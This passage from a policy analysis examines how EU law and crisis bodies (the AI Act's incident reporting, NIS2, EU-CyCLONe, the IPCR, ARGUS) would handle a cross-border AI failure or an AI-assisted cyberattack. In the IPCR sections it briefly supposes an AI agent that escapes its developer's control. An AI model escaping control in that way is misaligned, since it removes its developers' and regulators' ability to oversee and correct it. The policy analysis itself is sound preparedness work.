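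| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | Nothing, since the Omnibus |
| Motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment | Sector laws | Nothing |

If a diagnostic system misread scans in three countries and patients died, the manufacturer would report the deaths under medical device law. The AI regulators would receive a report only if the system had also interfered with patients' rights, for example by discriminating against a group of them. The draft guidance limits this category to significant, large-scale interference. One of its examples for infrastructure is a system that uses a stand-in for household income to decide whose power to cut, so that poorer areas lose electricity first.

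Under the draft's interpretation of Article 73, the software firm in the electricity example would not have to report the blackout or the patient's death. The European Commission reasons that the NIS2 and resilience directives already cover the relevant sectors, so providers of AI for infrastructure have to report only fundamental-rights breaches.

This seems to go further than the Act. Article 73(9) narrows the duty for providers that are themselves subject to an equivalent reporting law. The two directives bind the electricity company but not necessarily the firm that sold it the software. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the draft's definition section, which explains at length when an infrastructure failure is a serious incident and mentions failures already reported under NIS2. If the exemption covered all AI for infrastructure, the two-day deadline for disruptions would rarely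 apply.

A practical argument for the Commission's reading is that operators must send their first notice under the two directives within 24 hours. Under NIS2, that notice goes to a CSIRT or a cybersecurity authority, which is closer to crisis management than a product regulator is. But the electricity company writing the notice may not know that an update to another firm's model caused the fault, whereas the software firm might. Without the software firm's report, connecting blackouts in three countries could take longer.

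The draft also lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73, but the Omnibus has since removed it. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including on incident reports, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Commission does not appear to have published the final guidance by early December 2026. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, and the draft came out almost two months late. The Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025, especially on overlaps with other reporting duties. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

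The postponement has made the delay less urgent, but the draft still contains several blank passages and leaves the relationship with data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and other sector laws for later. Companies need answers before December 2027 because they have to decide in advance whom to notify.

### Systems under the AI Office

The AI Office, not a national regulator, will receive the incident reports for high-risk systems in its sole charge, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. These are systems built on the provider's own model and systems in the largest platforms and search engines. The amended Article 75 makes four exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model:

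- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to systems in the large platforms and search engines. The Office supervises providers but usually not their customers. If a company uses a recruitment system made by another firm, the Office supervises the maker and a national regulator supervises the company. The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for AI that the Union's institutions use.

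In the electricity example, the software firm built its system on another company's model, so it would report to national regulators. This keeps the case at the national level, where authorities also handle power cuts, but the Office could be examining the model while three national regulators examine the product built on it.

For systems that the Office alone supervises, Article 75(1a) keeps the deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days and the seven-day limit for taking measures. The Office must then promptly send the relevant information to the regulator of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be a country where the incident occurred. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system causes deaths in Portugal and Poland, the Office must inform the Irish regulator, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Portuguese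 or Polish ones.

The Office could still contact the affected states, and would have to before withdrawing or restricting the system on their markets. But they may need the report before the Office has decided on any measure. An explicit duty to inform every affected state would have been a small addition to the text.

The Omnibus also lets the Office inspect company premises, order a company to explain its system and require it to keep data when investigating these systems. A company that fails to answer a formal information request risks daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. However, Article 75a(8) lets the Office use the information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it hard to share that information with other authorities in a crisis.

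### How many national authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute found that nine had designated both by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, had made partial progress, such as a draft law or one of the two designations. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

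In March 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact had eight entries out of a possible 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission can take legal action against states that fail to designate an authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The Omnibus cites the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

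CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, however, reports that all member states have notified the Commission of their authorities. Some states may have caught up since June. The law firm's total also probably includes existing inspectors of products such as lifts and toys, who take on AI as an extra task, while the Institute looked for formal designations under the AI Act.

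A designated authority may not be ready to handle an incident. There is no public count of how many authorities have technical staff, a reporting form or someone on duty at weekends. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. However, none of them has yet had to process a compulsory report under Article 73.

National structures also differ a good deal. In Cyprus, one commissioner is the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Ireland has divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, so a provider reporting an urgent incident would first have to work out which one to notify. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency, so incident reports there would go directly to a body that also deals with cyberattacks.

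## Cyber coordination through the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe

Nobody has to report under Article 73 yet, but many companies already have to report cyber incidents. Those reports can reach the EU's crisis bodies. A company reports to its national authorities, national technicians compare their findings in the CSIRTs network, and EU-CyCLONe works out the consequences for governments. An AI incident would probably take this route if it looked like a cyberattack or disabled computer systems.

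### What companies report

Organisations file most incident reports under the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), the Union's general cybersecurity law for important sectors. The directive applies to "essential" and "important" entities, which are mostly medium-sized and large organisations. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 18 sectors. Eleven are "of high criticality", including energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and seven are other critical sectors, such as manufacturing and food. Regulators supervise essential entities more closely, but the reporting deadlines are the same for both groups.

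These organisations must report every "significant incident", meaning one that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to their services, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. This is broader than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because potential harm is enough. A hospital that finds intruders in its network may have to report the intrusion even if they have not yet switched anything off.

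Manufacturers of software and hardware have a similar duty under the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847). From 11 September 2026, over a year before most of the Act's other rules apply, they must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security.

| Report | NIS2: significant incident | Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability |
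|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | One month after the notification | One month after the notification | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

The first two deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the problem. Under NIS2, the early warning can be very short, since it mainly has to indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of the severity and impact, and the final report covers the likely cause. If the incident is still ongoing after a month, the organisation sends a progress report and completes the final report later.

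These deadlines are much shorter than those in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have 24 hours to send its first report, while the model's provider would have five days after learning that the model was involved.

If an incident concerns two or more member states, the CSIRT or other authority that receives the NIS2 report should inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. This duty is clearer than the one in Article 75(1a) of the AI Act, which requires the AI Office to inform only the provider's home regulator.

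In the electricity example, three CSIRTs might receive early warnings on the same day and would have to spot that the failures had a common cause. Common reporting templates may help them. The member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on these templates on 26 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*.

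The model's provider might not have to report to a CSIRT. AI development is not itself one of the 18 sectors NIS2 covers, so a provider's duties under the directive depend on what else it does, such as running a cloud service. The software firm that made the forecasting system might have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, but only if the fault affected the product's security. An update that only made the forecasts inaccurate would probably not have to be reported.

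Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act sets out a route for a manufacturer's report to reach a crisis network. Manufacturers report to a national CSIRT and ENISA at the same time, and ENISA informs EU-CyCLONe if the information matters for managing a large-scale incident.

### From a national report to a large-scale incident

The Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint has four definitions that build on one another. The right-hand column below gives the usual response for each, although the Blueprint does not strictly tie each response to a definition.

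| Term | Test | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Something compromises data, or services that depend on network and information systems | The organisation deals with it, sometimes with help from its CSIRT |
| Significant incident | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage, actual or potential | The organisation reports it |
| Large-scale cybersecurity incident | One state cannot cope, or at least two states suffer a significant impact | The two networks coordinate |
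| Cyber crisis | The single market cannot function properly, or public safety is at serious risk in several states or the whole Union | The Council may coordinate through the IPCR |

None of these definitions requires an attacker. An incident that overwhelms one country counts as large-scale even if it does not cross a border. A small country with few specialists could therefore reach the threshold sooner than a large one.

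The definitions give no number of hospitals, customers or euros at which an impact becomes "significant", so two governments could judge the same event differently. Most incidents, however, fall far below the threshold. Muncaster (2026) reports in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* that ENISA analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025 for its latest threat report, and 51 percent were low-impact denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic.

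The attack on hospitals from Portugal to Poland shows how a case would move up the system:

1. A Portuguese hospital finds the intrusion and sends an early warning. The Portuguese CSIRT helps it to respond.
2. The CSIRT shares technical details, such as the addresses and tools the attackers used, in the CSIRTs network.
3. The Polish CSIRT recognises the same traces in its own country. The network's members look for the cause and for ways to stop the attack.
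4. The network combines the national reports with ENISA's help, presents them to EU-CyCLONe and advises it on whether this may be a large-scale incident.
5. EU-CyCLONe assesses the effects on health care, proposes measures and briefs the Council.

The hospital has a fixed deadline for reporting, but the Cyber Blueprint sets no time limit for the CSIRTs network's advice or EU-CyCLONe's assessment. It encourages national authorities to share information about significant incidents through the two networks but cannot require them to. NIS2 requires them to warn other affected states, but the Portuguese CSIRT can warn Poland only once it knows or suspects that Poland is affected.

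The timing could be a serious problem if attackers use AI agents. ENISA has warned that AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a weakness, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026). If an intrusion can spread from Portugal to Poland within a day, it may reach Polish hospitals before the first Portuguese warning is due.

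### Who activates the networks

Each network decides for itself whether to activate. The CSIRTs network can advise EU-CyCLONe that an incident looks large-scale, but EU-CyCLONe doesn't have to act on the advice and can activate without it. The Cyber Blueprint doesn't give any single body the job of declaring that a large-scale incident or a cyber crisis has begun.

Keeping the decisions separate is useful because an incident may need one network more than the other. A new kind of malware may need urgent technical work before it has caused much disruption, so the CSIRTs network might activate alone. If a faulty update has stopped trains in five countries and the supplier has already explained the fault, there may be little left for the CSIRTs network to investigate, but governments will still need EU-CyCLONe to find out which services have stopped.

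One network could start work while the other waits. To avoid this, the Council called on the two networks to agree "without delay" on how they would work together in a large-scale incident. NIS2 had already provided for such an agreement, so the Council's call suggests that the arrangements were still incomplete in June 2025.

Governments did not want a more centralised system. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025) reports a consensus among those consulted against creating new structures or interfering with the networks' internal procedures. Respecting those limits made the Cyber Blueprint easier to agree on but left the networks to settle some of the hardest questions themselves.

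### What EU-CyCLONe can and cannot do

EU-CyCLONe mainly produces information and advice. In a large-scale incident, its members can provide:

- an assessment of the consequences in each country and for the Union;
- proposals for limiting the damage;
- situation reports, which can feed into the ISAA reports if the IPCR is active;
- briefings for the Council;
- an overview of what governments are telling the public.

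EU-CyCLONe cannot order a government or a company to do anything. If its members concluded that every hospital should disconnect a certain AI product, each national authority would decide whether to advise its own hospitals to do so or, where national law allows, order them to. EU-CyCLONe also could not make the product's supplier undo an update.

Its advice could still matter a good deal, because a health ministry that knows the same failure has occurred in four other countries has a better reason to act than one that knows only about its own hospitals. ENISA also keeps an up-to-date contact list of the network's officers and executives, so national authorities should at least know whom to call.

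The Commission is a member of EU-CyCLONe when a potential or ongoing large-scale incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services and activities covered by NIS2, and an observer in other cases. It would be a member during a blackout or an attack on hospitals, but probably only an observer if the incident were confined to schools, because education is not one of the 18 sectors NIS2 covers. The Cyber Blueprint does not explain what a member can do that an observer cannot. The Commission is always an observer in the CSIRTs network.

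CERT-EU supports the Commission in EU-CyCLONe. The AI Office has no seat of its own, so it would depend on colleagues elsewhere in the Commission to pass on information.

If the attackers may be criminals, the police also need the technical evidence. The Cyber Blueprint calls for the CSIRTs network and Europol to keep in close touch, including through named contacts in a large-scale incident. Investigation may conflict with recovery, for example when a hospital's technicians want to wipe an infected computer and put it back into service but investigators need it left untouched.

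### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is the part of the cyber system that provides practical help, through incident response services that the Union has contracted in advance from private companies.

ENISA runs the Reserve under an agreement with the Commission, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The agency already had several years of experience with a similar programme, the Cybersecurity Support Action. EU-CyCLONe works with ENISA and the Commission on the form for requesting help, and governments that submit a request tell EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network. This should alert other countries early that one of them is struggling.

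A country can request help from the Reserve before an incident becomes large-scale. The legal text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung* describes the Reserve as part of a wider emergency mechanism that helps states prepare for, respond to and start recovering from both significant and large-scale incidents. Severe damage to a single hospital group could therefore be enough for a request.

The 24-hour target for the Reserve's help comes from the non-binding Cyber Blueprint, and the Commission could set different rules in later legislation. An incident that hit many countries at once would strain the Reserve most, because they would all want the same specialists at the same time.

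The Reserve is best suited to cyberattacks. Its specialists can cut off infected computers, find out how the attackers got in and help restore systems from backups. They would be less useful in the electricity example, where the computers work normally but the AI model produces wrong forecasts. They might help the companies return to an older forecasting method, but only the model's provider could correct the model.

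Governments can also call on cyber rapid response teams, which pool civilian and military experts from several member states under the Union's defence cooperation. Like the Reserve, these teams help only on request.

After a serious incident, the Commission or EU-CyCLONe can ask ENISA to review its causes, its effects and the response. ENISA needs the approval of the member state concerned, so a government that had handled an incident badly could block a review that other member states might have learned from.

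### Where AI fits in the Cyber Blueprint

The AI Act entered into force ten months before the Council adopted the Cyber Blueprint, but the Blueprint's annexes mention neither the Act nor the AI Office. Annex II lists the main actors and crisis mechanisms, and Annex III lists the relevant laws. A cyber official who used these lists to find help with a failing AI model would not learn that the Union has a supervisor for such models.

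The two sides can still talk to each other despite the omission. The Cyber Blueprint follows an "all-hazards approach" and calls on all actors to tell the relevant networks about signs of a potential large-scale incident. The Commission is one of these actors and the AI Office is part of it, so officials could reasonably read the call as covering the Office. But they would have to infer that themselves, perhaps during an incident.

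Annex II also lists sectors alongside their own crisis groups and procedures. The entry is "n/a" for digital infrastructure (which includes cloud services and data centres), digital providers (which include search engines and social networks) and companies that manage other firms' IT. A failure of a widely used AI model might first become visible in these sectors.

| Sector | Crisis mechanism in Annex II |
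|---|---|
| Electricity | Electricity Coordination Group |
| Air transport | European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell |
| Health | Eleven entries, including the Health Security Committee and the Early Warning and Response System |
| Banking | A coordination framework for systemic cyber incidents, still under development in June 2025 |
| Digital infrastructure | n/a |
| Digital providers | n/a |
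| IT service management | n/a |

The lack of a separate crisis group for digital companies may be less of a gap than it looks. The Council wanted to avoid sectoral bodies that duplicated EU-CyCLONe's work, and such a group might have done so. But EU-CyCLONe's members are national cyber crisis authorities with expertise in attacks and outages. They may not know how to tell whether a language model has become unreliable or which version its customers should go back to.

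The electricity companies in the example would be in a better position. Their sector has the Electricity Coordination Group and binding rules on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows. These rules cover crisis management, as well as cooperation with the CSIRTs and EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident affects other sectors that depend on electricity.

In its July 2026 action plan, the Commission linked AI more closely to cybersecurity by treating the AI Act, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Cyber Solidarity Act (which created the Reserve) as parts of one framework. It also plans to support a European centre in 2027 that would evaluate AI models and give early warnings of risks it found.

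Under the plan, the Commission and ENISA were due to prepare guidance by the end of 2026 on how European organisations can get access to AI models with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance should include steps to take if a provider or a foreign government withdraws that access. Those steps would matter during an incident if national CSIRTs relied on an American model to analyse attacks.

### The CrowdStrike outage

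The closest precedent for an AI model failing in several countries at once is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which involved ordinary software and no attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, released a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals in several countries postponed treatment.

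CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because the computers that had already crashed could not simply download a corrected version. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time.

The outage seems to fit the Cyber Blueprint's definition of a large-scale cybersecurity incident because it made computer services unavailable and had a significant impact on more than one member state. It would qualify even though there was no attacker. NIS2's early warning also covers such incidents, since one of its purposes is to establish whether the organisation suspects a malicious act.

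The outage provides less evidence of how well the networks perform. The Commission was already consulting governments on a new Cyber Blueprint in September 2024, less than two months after the outage, but the final text does not mention CrowdStrike or record whether either network activated, what they shared or whether their work made any difference. The NIS2 deadlines were also not yet in general use, because member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law.

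An AI failure could be easier to repair than the CrowdStrike fault. If a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can restore the previous version for every customer at once. But the failure might be harder to notice. A computer crash is obvious, while an electricity forecast that is wrong by 15 percent may look normal until supply runs short. The CSIRTs might receive their first reports hours apart, with different descriptions of the problem.

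A deliberate attack can take the same form. In September 2025, attackers disabled a single IT supplier and disrupted airports in Berlin, Brussels and Dublin (Rhein-Zeitung, *Rechnungshof*, 2026). In the first few hours, the people affected may be unable to tell an attack from a faulty update, so it makes sense for both kinds of incident to start with the same report to the same authorities.

### Progress since 2025

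The Cyber Blueprint came with several tasks and deadlines, which are a useful way to check progress because most of them have a date.

| Task | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| First yearly programme of cyber exercises | Commission | 6 June 2026 |
| A test of the Blueprint in the next Cyber Europe exercise | ENISA | June 2026, when the exercise took place |
| Diagrams of information flows and decisions | EU-CyCLONe | 20 June 2026 |
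| Proposal for compatible secure communication tools | Commission | End of 2026 |
| Common scale for the severity of incidents | EU-CyCLONe | 6 June 2027 |
| Agreement on the secure communication tools | Council, Commission, High Representative and both networks | End of 2027 |

ENISA held the test of the Cyber Blueprint on time, as part of Cyber Europe, a large exercise it runs every two years. About 5,000 experts took part on 10 and 11 June 2026, and the scenario was a cyberattack that severely disrupted rail and maritime transport. According to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026), this was the first EU-wide test of the Blueprint.

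The number of participants doesn't show how well the exercise went. It would be more useful to know how long the CSIRTs network took to advise EU-CyCLONe, and whether the officials briefing ministers had the same understanding of the incident as the technicians, but no public evaluation seems to be available yet. Because the scenario involved an attacker, the exercise was a better test for the hospital example than for a faulty AI update.

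The flow diagrams were due nine days after the exercise ended, so the participants may have had to practise without a final version. EU-CyCLONe has no obligation to publish the diagrams, so outsiders may never be able to check whether it met the deadline. AI companies and the AI Office would benefit from seeing at least a simplified version, because they are not in the networks and need to know where to send their information.

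The severity scale isn't due until June 2027. It should reflect the effects on services, the number and importance of the organisations affected, and the financial, reputational and political damage. Until it exists, one country may rate an outage as severe while another rates it as moderate, which makes it harder for EU-CyCLONe to combine the national reports.

A more basic problem is that officials might be unable to reach the platforms on which they share information if an attack disrupted the internet or telephone networks. The Cyber Blueprint calls on governments and EU bodies to prepare for this, but under the Council's timetable, the institutions and networks have until the end of 2027 to agree on a common set of secure communication tools.

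### The auditors' criticism

In September 2026 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the Union's spending, published Special report 19/2026, *Detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents*. According to Muncaster, the auditors found that the Union's €1.4 billion cybersecurity budget was doing some good but identified "insufficient exchange of information" as a major weakness.

The auditors found that the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe lacked formally defined roles, which made it harder for them to work together. In June 2025, the Council had told the two networks to resolve this problem "without delay". Auditors usually finish collecting evidence some months before they publish, so they may not have been able to consider the flow diagrams or the June exercise. The finding is still worrying, because the networks are supposed to work together to turn technical facts into advice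 for governments.

Some other obstacles are outside the networks' control. Several member states were slow to write NIS2 into national law, and national security laws limit what governments can share. The auditors also found that ENISA and the Commission's cyber situation centre were duplicating each other's threat monitoring. In a fast-moving incident, this could leave officials with two accounts to reconcile.

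The European Cybersecurity Alert System has also been delayed. It is meant to detect threats early through national centres and cross-border hubs, and the hubs should alert EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network to signs of a large-scale incident. Two hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not started work because of procurement delays. The system also lacked the necessary cooperation agreements, technical standards and a common way to classify information. Roughly 20 months after the Union set it up, the system was still not fully operational, according to Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026). Without the hubs, the networks depend more on victims to notice and report attacks.

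The auditors also found that, at the time of their checks, nobody was vetting the organisations that received EU cybersecurity funding for influence from countries outside the Union. Sensitive information could therefore have reached foreign authorities. Governments that worry about this may share less information, which would make the main problem worse.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the Union should learn from the United States, where the federal cybersecurity agency distributes technical warning signs automatically and in real time. This could help the CSIRTs a good deal, especially against AI agents that act faster than people can write reports. It would help EU-CyCLONe less, because its members have to judge how an attack affects hospitals or railways and how governments should respond.

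Two months earlier, the Commission had called the cybersecurity laws a "solid framework" in its action plan, saying they could withstand new threats if governments implemented them effectively. This is compatible with the auditors' view, because most of their complaints are about implementation. The unclear roles of the two networks are harder to attribute to poor implementation, since the laws and the Cyber Blueprint left the networks to settle many of the details themselves.

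In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the regulation that sets out ENISA's tasks, and amending NIS2. The proposal, described in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026), would give ENISA a stronger operational role, but it can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree. A stronger ENISA could help connect the two networks, because it already runs the secretariat of both and receives many of the reports. It would still depend on national governments to share what they know.

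## Political coordination through the IPCR

The Council uses the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), a set of procedures for sharing information and holding meetings, to bring ministers together to agree on a response to a cyber incident. EU-CyCLONe can brief ministers on the incident, but it cannot convene them.

The Council made its first crisis coordination arrangements in 2006, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the bombings in Madrid and London and the Indian Ocean tsunami. It developed them into the IPCR in 2013 and set out the IPCR in a legal act, Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993, in 2018.

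### What counts as a crisis

Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's 2018 decision defines a crisis as a situation with such wide impact or political significance that governments need to coordinate at EU level. The definition sets no minimum number of countries or casualties, and the crisis can start inside or outside the Union.

The definition is also somewhat circular. A situation is a crisis if it needs political coordination, and the country holding the Council presidency decides whether it does. This makes the IPCR flexible, because nobody has to establish whether a blackout was "irreversible" or whether an AI model caused it, as they might under the AI Act. An AI agent that had escaped its developer's control without harming anyone could count as a crisis if governments were worried enough.

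The drawback is that nobody can be sure in advance when the presidency will act. A regulator who thinks an AI incident needs ministers' attention has no threshold to cite and must make a political case.

### From a monitoring page to full activation

The 2018 decision provides for two modes of activation: information sharing and full activation. It also allows a monitoring page without activation, which the Council of the EU lists on its website as a third mode.

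| | Monitoring | Information sharing | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Council's secretariat, with the presidency's agreement | The presidency, or the secretariat, the Commission and the diplomatic service jointly | The presidency |
| Who else has a say | An affected state, the Commission or the diplomatic service can ask for a page | The presidency consults the Commission, the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief) and, as appropriate, affected states; if the other three bodies decide, they consult the presidency | The presidency consults the same parties as for information sharing |
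| What starts to flow | Existing reports | ISAA reports and contributions to a crisis page | The same, plus proposals for EU action |
| Meetings | None required | Roundtables, if the presidency wants them | Roundtables, then ambassadors or ministers |

A monitoring page gathers existing reports in one shared place, without requiring new ones. The Cyber Blueprint says the presidency may open one when a crisis might be developing. In the hospital example, governments could use it to read EU-CyCLONe's assessment alongside reports from health authorities while deciding whether to escalate the response.

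The IPCR's information-sharing mode adds analysis. Three bodies can jointly start it. This could help in an AI incident because one of them is the Commission, which includes the AI Office. On a plain reading of the rule, they must consult the presidency but do not need its consent. The Council's secretariat, another of the three, seems very unlikely to go against the presidency's wishes, but the rule would help if the presidency had no strong view.

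Full activation is for preparing a response. Any member state can invite the presidency to activate the IPCR, but the presidency can decline unless the state has invoked the solidarity clause. The presidency can move between the modes at any time. It must inform the ambassadors' committee (Coreper) and the European Parliament without delay.

The decision sets no time limit for activating the IPCR or holding a first meeting, so the timing depends largely on the presidency, which changes every six months. Ireland holds it in December 2026 and Lithuania takes over on 1 January 2027, so the presidency would change during the response to an incident over the New Year.

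### How ISAA reports are made

The Commission and the European External Action Service write the ISAA reports with their existing staff. They use information from EU agencies and from national crisis centres, which send theirs mainly through the IPCR's web platform. The presidency gives them guidance on what politicians need to know.

A report has to combine this material into one account of the situation. It covers what governments and others have done and analyses how the crisis could develop. After a blackout in three countries, for example, it might show where the power was still out, which governments had asked for help and whether water supplies were at risk.

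The report would mention a faulty AI model only if somebody had supplied that information. The Commission staff who write it could ask the AI Office, although the 2018 decision predates the AI Act and does not mention the Office. A national market surveillance authority would probably have to send information through its own government, because the decision's examples of contributors include national crisis centres but not product regulators.

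Member states only have to "endeavour" to contribute information in good time. In a cyber incident, the reports from EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network remain the main accounts of the operational and technical situation, and the ISAA reports can draw on them. Facts about an intrusion at a Portuguese hospital, for example, may pass through the national CSIRT, both networks and an ISAA report before they reach ministers. The decision requires ISAA reports to arrive in time for formal discussions but sets no deadline for the first one.

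The company that made the AI model would not normally see the information on the IPCR web platform. Only the Council's secretariat, the member states, the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service and relevant EU agencies have access, and Coreper must authorise disclosure to anyone else. This protects sensitive information, but it also prevents the engineers who understand the fault from correcting mistakes in the reports.

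### What happens at a roundtable

A roundtable is an informal crisis meeting chaired by the presidency. The presidency always invites the Commission, the diplomatic service and the office of the President of the European Council, the body of EU heads of state or government. It can also invite affected member states, experts, international organisations and representatives of other countries. Specialists from the AI Office or the model's provider could therefore attend. In a cyber crisis, the Blueprint advises the presidency to consider inviting EU-CyCLONe.

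In information-sharing mode, the participants discuss what they know, what they still need to find out and whether full activation is necessary. Once the IPCR is in full mode, they draft proposals for the Council to discuss and, if needed, adopt.

A 2026 meeting gives some idea of the routine. According to CNA's *Cyprus Presidency convenes meeting on Middle East crisis*, the diplomatic service and the Commission opened with a briefing on the situation on the ground, particularly the humanitarian effects. They and the member states then presented further information.

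Under the Cyber Blueprint, a roundtable can also identify a gap in the response, invite an EU body to deal with it and hear the result at a later meeting. This may be its most practical use in an AI incident. For example, if nobody knew which hospitals were running a faulty version of a model, the roundtable could ask the Commission to get this information from the provider.

The participants can also agree on common public messages, with help from an informal network of government communicators. If one government told hospitals to stop using a product while its neighbour called it safe, people would have good reason to doubt both.

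### What the IPCR cannot do

The IPCR has no budget of its own, no staff to send to an affected country, and no power to bind a company or a member state. Ministers could agree that hospitals should disconnect an AI product, but each government would then have to act under its own law.

The Council can adopt binding measures, but it needs a legal basis outside the IPCR. *Managing Crises, Sharing Power* (Hollander and van Loon, 2026) discusses the emergency clause in Article 122 TFEU, which lets the Council act by qualified majority without the European Parliament. The Council used this clause to pass energy measures after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and, in December 2025, to freeze Russian assets indefinitely.

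It is uncertain whether Article 122 could support measures against a failing AI model, because it deals with economic difficulties, particularly in the supply of goods such as energy. It might fit a blackout better than an escaped agent. The Council would also need a proposal from the Commission. For taking a model off the market, the Commission's interim measures under the AI Act would be a more obvious tool.

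### The solidarity clause

The presidency loses its discretion over activating the IPCR if a member state invokes the solidarity clause (Article 222 TFEU). It must then activate full mode immediately, without consulting anyone first, and maintain it for as long as the invocation remains active.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2014/415/EU* (2014) defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. The definition does not depend on the cause, so an AI failure could qualify if its effects were severe enough.

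The harder condition is that the crisis must "clearly overwhelm" the affected state's ability to respond. The state makes this judgement itself, but only after using the means available at national and EU level. A government whose hospitals were under attack would be expected to try options such as the Cybersecurity Reserve first, so the clause is a last resort and a poor way to get an early meeting.

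To invoke the clause, the state's political authorities write to the Council presidency and to the President of the Commission. The Commission and the High Representative must then:

- identify the EU instruments and military capabilities that could help;
- take the measures those instruments provide for;
- tell the Council whether they are sufficient;
- produce regular ISAA reports.

The clause gives a state more attention and a more organised search for help, but the 2014 decision relies on existing instruments and provides no additional resources. The decision also has no defence implications, so a government that regarded a cyberattack as armed aggression would need to invoke other parts of the treaties.

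The clause fits a single overwhelming event better than a long series of smaller ones. Bendiek and Hemmelskamp ask when the combined effects of repeated cyberattacks would trigger it. In their data, the number of operations against EU targets fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, but the number of targets affected rose from 357 to 388. The phrase "any situation" seems wide enough to include a series of attacks, but a government that had coped with each one separately would struggle to show that it was clearly overwhelmed. Criminals could cause this kind of strain by using AI agents to carry out many moderate attacks.

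### ARGUS, the Commission's own system

ARGUS is roughly the Commission's internal equivalent of the IPCR, which coordinates among governments. According to the Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint, ARGUS brings together the relevant departments and the commissioners' private offices to decide on measures in a major cross-border crisis.

ARGUS also covers "foreseeable or imminent threats", so the Commission could use it before an AI incident had caused any harm. It is probably the easiest crisis mechanism for the AI Office to use, since the Office is part of the Commission. The Office could warn the Commission's energy and health departments about a faulty model without any government's agreement.

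ARGUS has no power over companies, but the Commission does under the AI Act. Officials who learned through ARGUS that a model was failing could advise the Commission on an information request or an interim measure, though the legal conditions for each would still apply.

The Commission can run ARGUS alongside the IPCR. On 28 January 2020, the Commission's president activated the second phase of ARGUS for Covid-19, and the Croatian presidency activated the IPCR.

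### The record since 2015

The presidency first activated the IPCR in October 2015, because of the migration and refugee crisis. The table gives the main activations listed by the Council of the European Union as of October 2026. The Covid-19 dates come from the Croatian presidency's paper *Preparation of the Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council session* (Council of the EU, 2020).

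| Crisis | Onset | First step | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration and refugees | During 2015 | Information sharing, October 2015 | November 2015 |
| Covid-19 | First EU cases, 24 January 2020 | Information sharing, 28 January 2020 (after 4 days) | 2 March 2020 (after 38 days) |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Full activation | 27 February 2022 (after 3 days) |
| War in the Middle East | 7 October 2023 | Monitoring, 16 October 2023 (after 9 days) | 19 October 2023 (after 12 days) |
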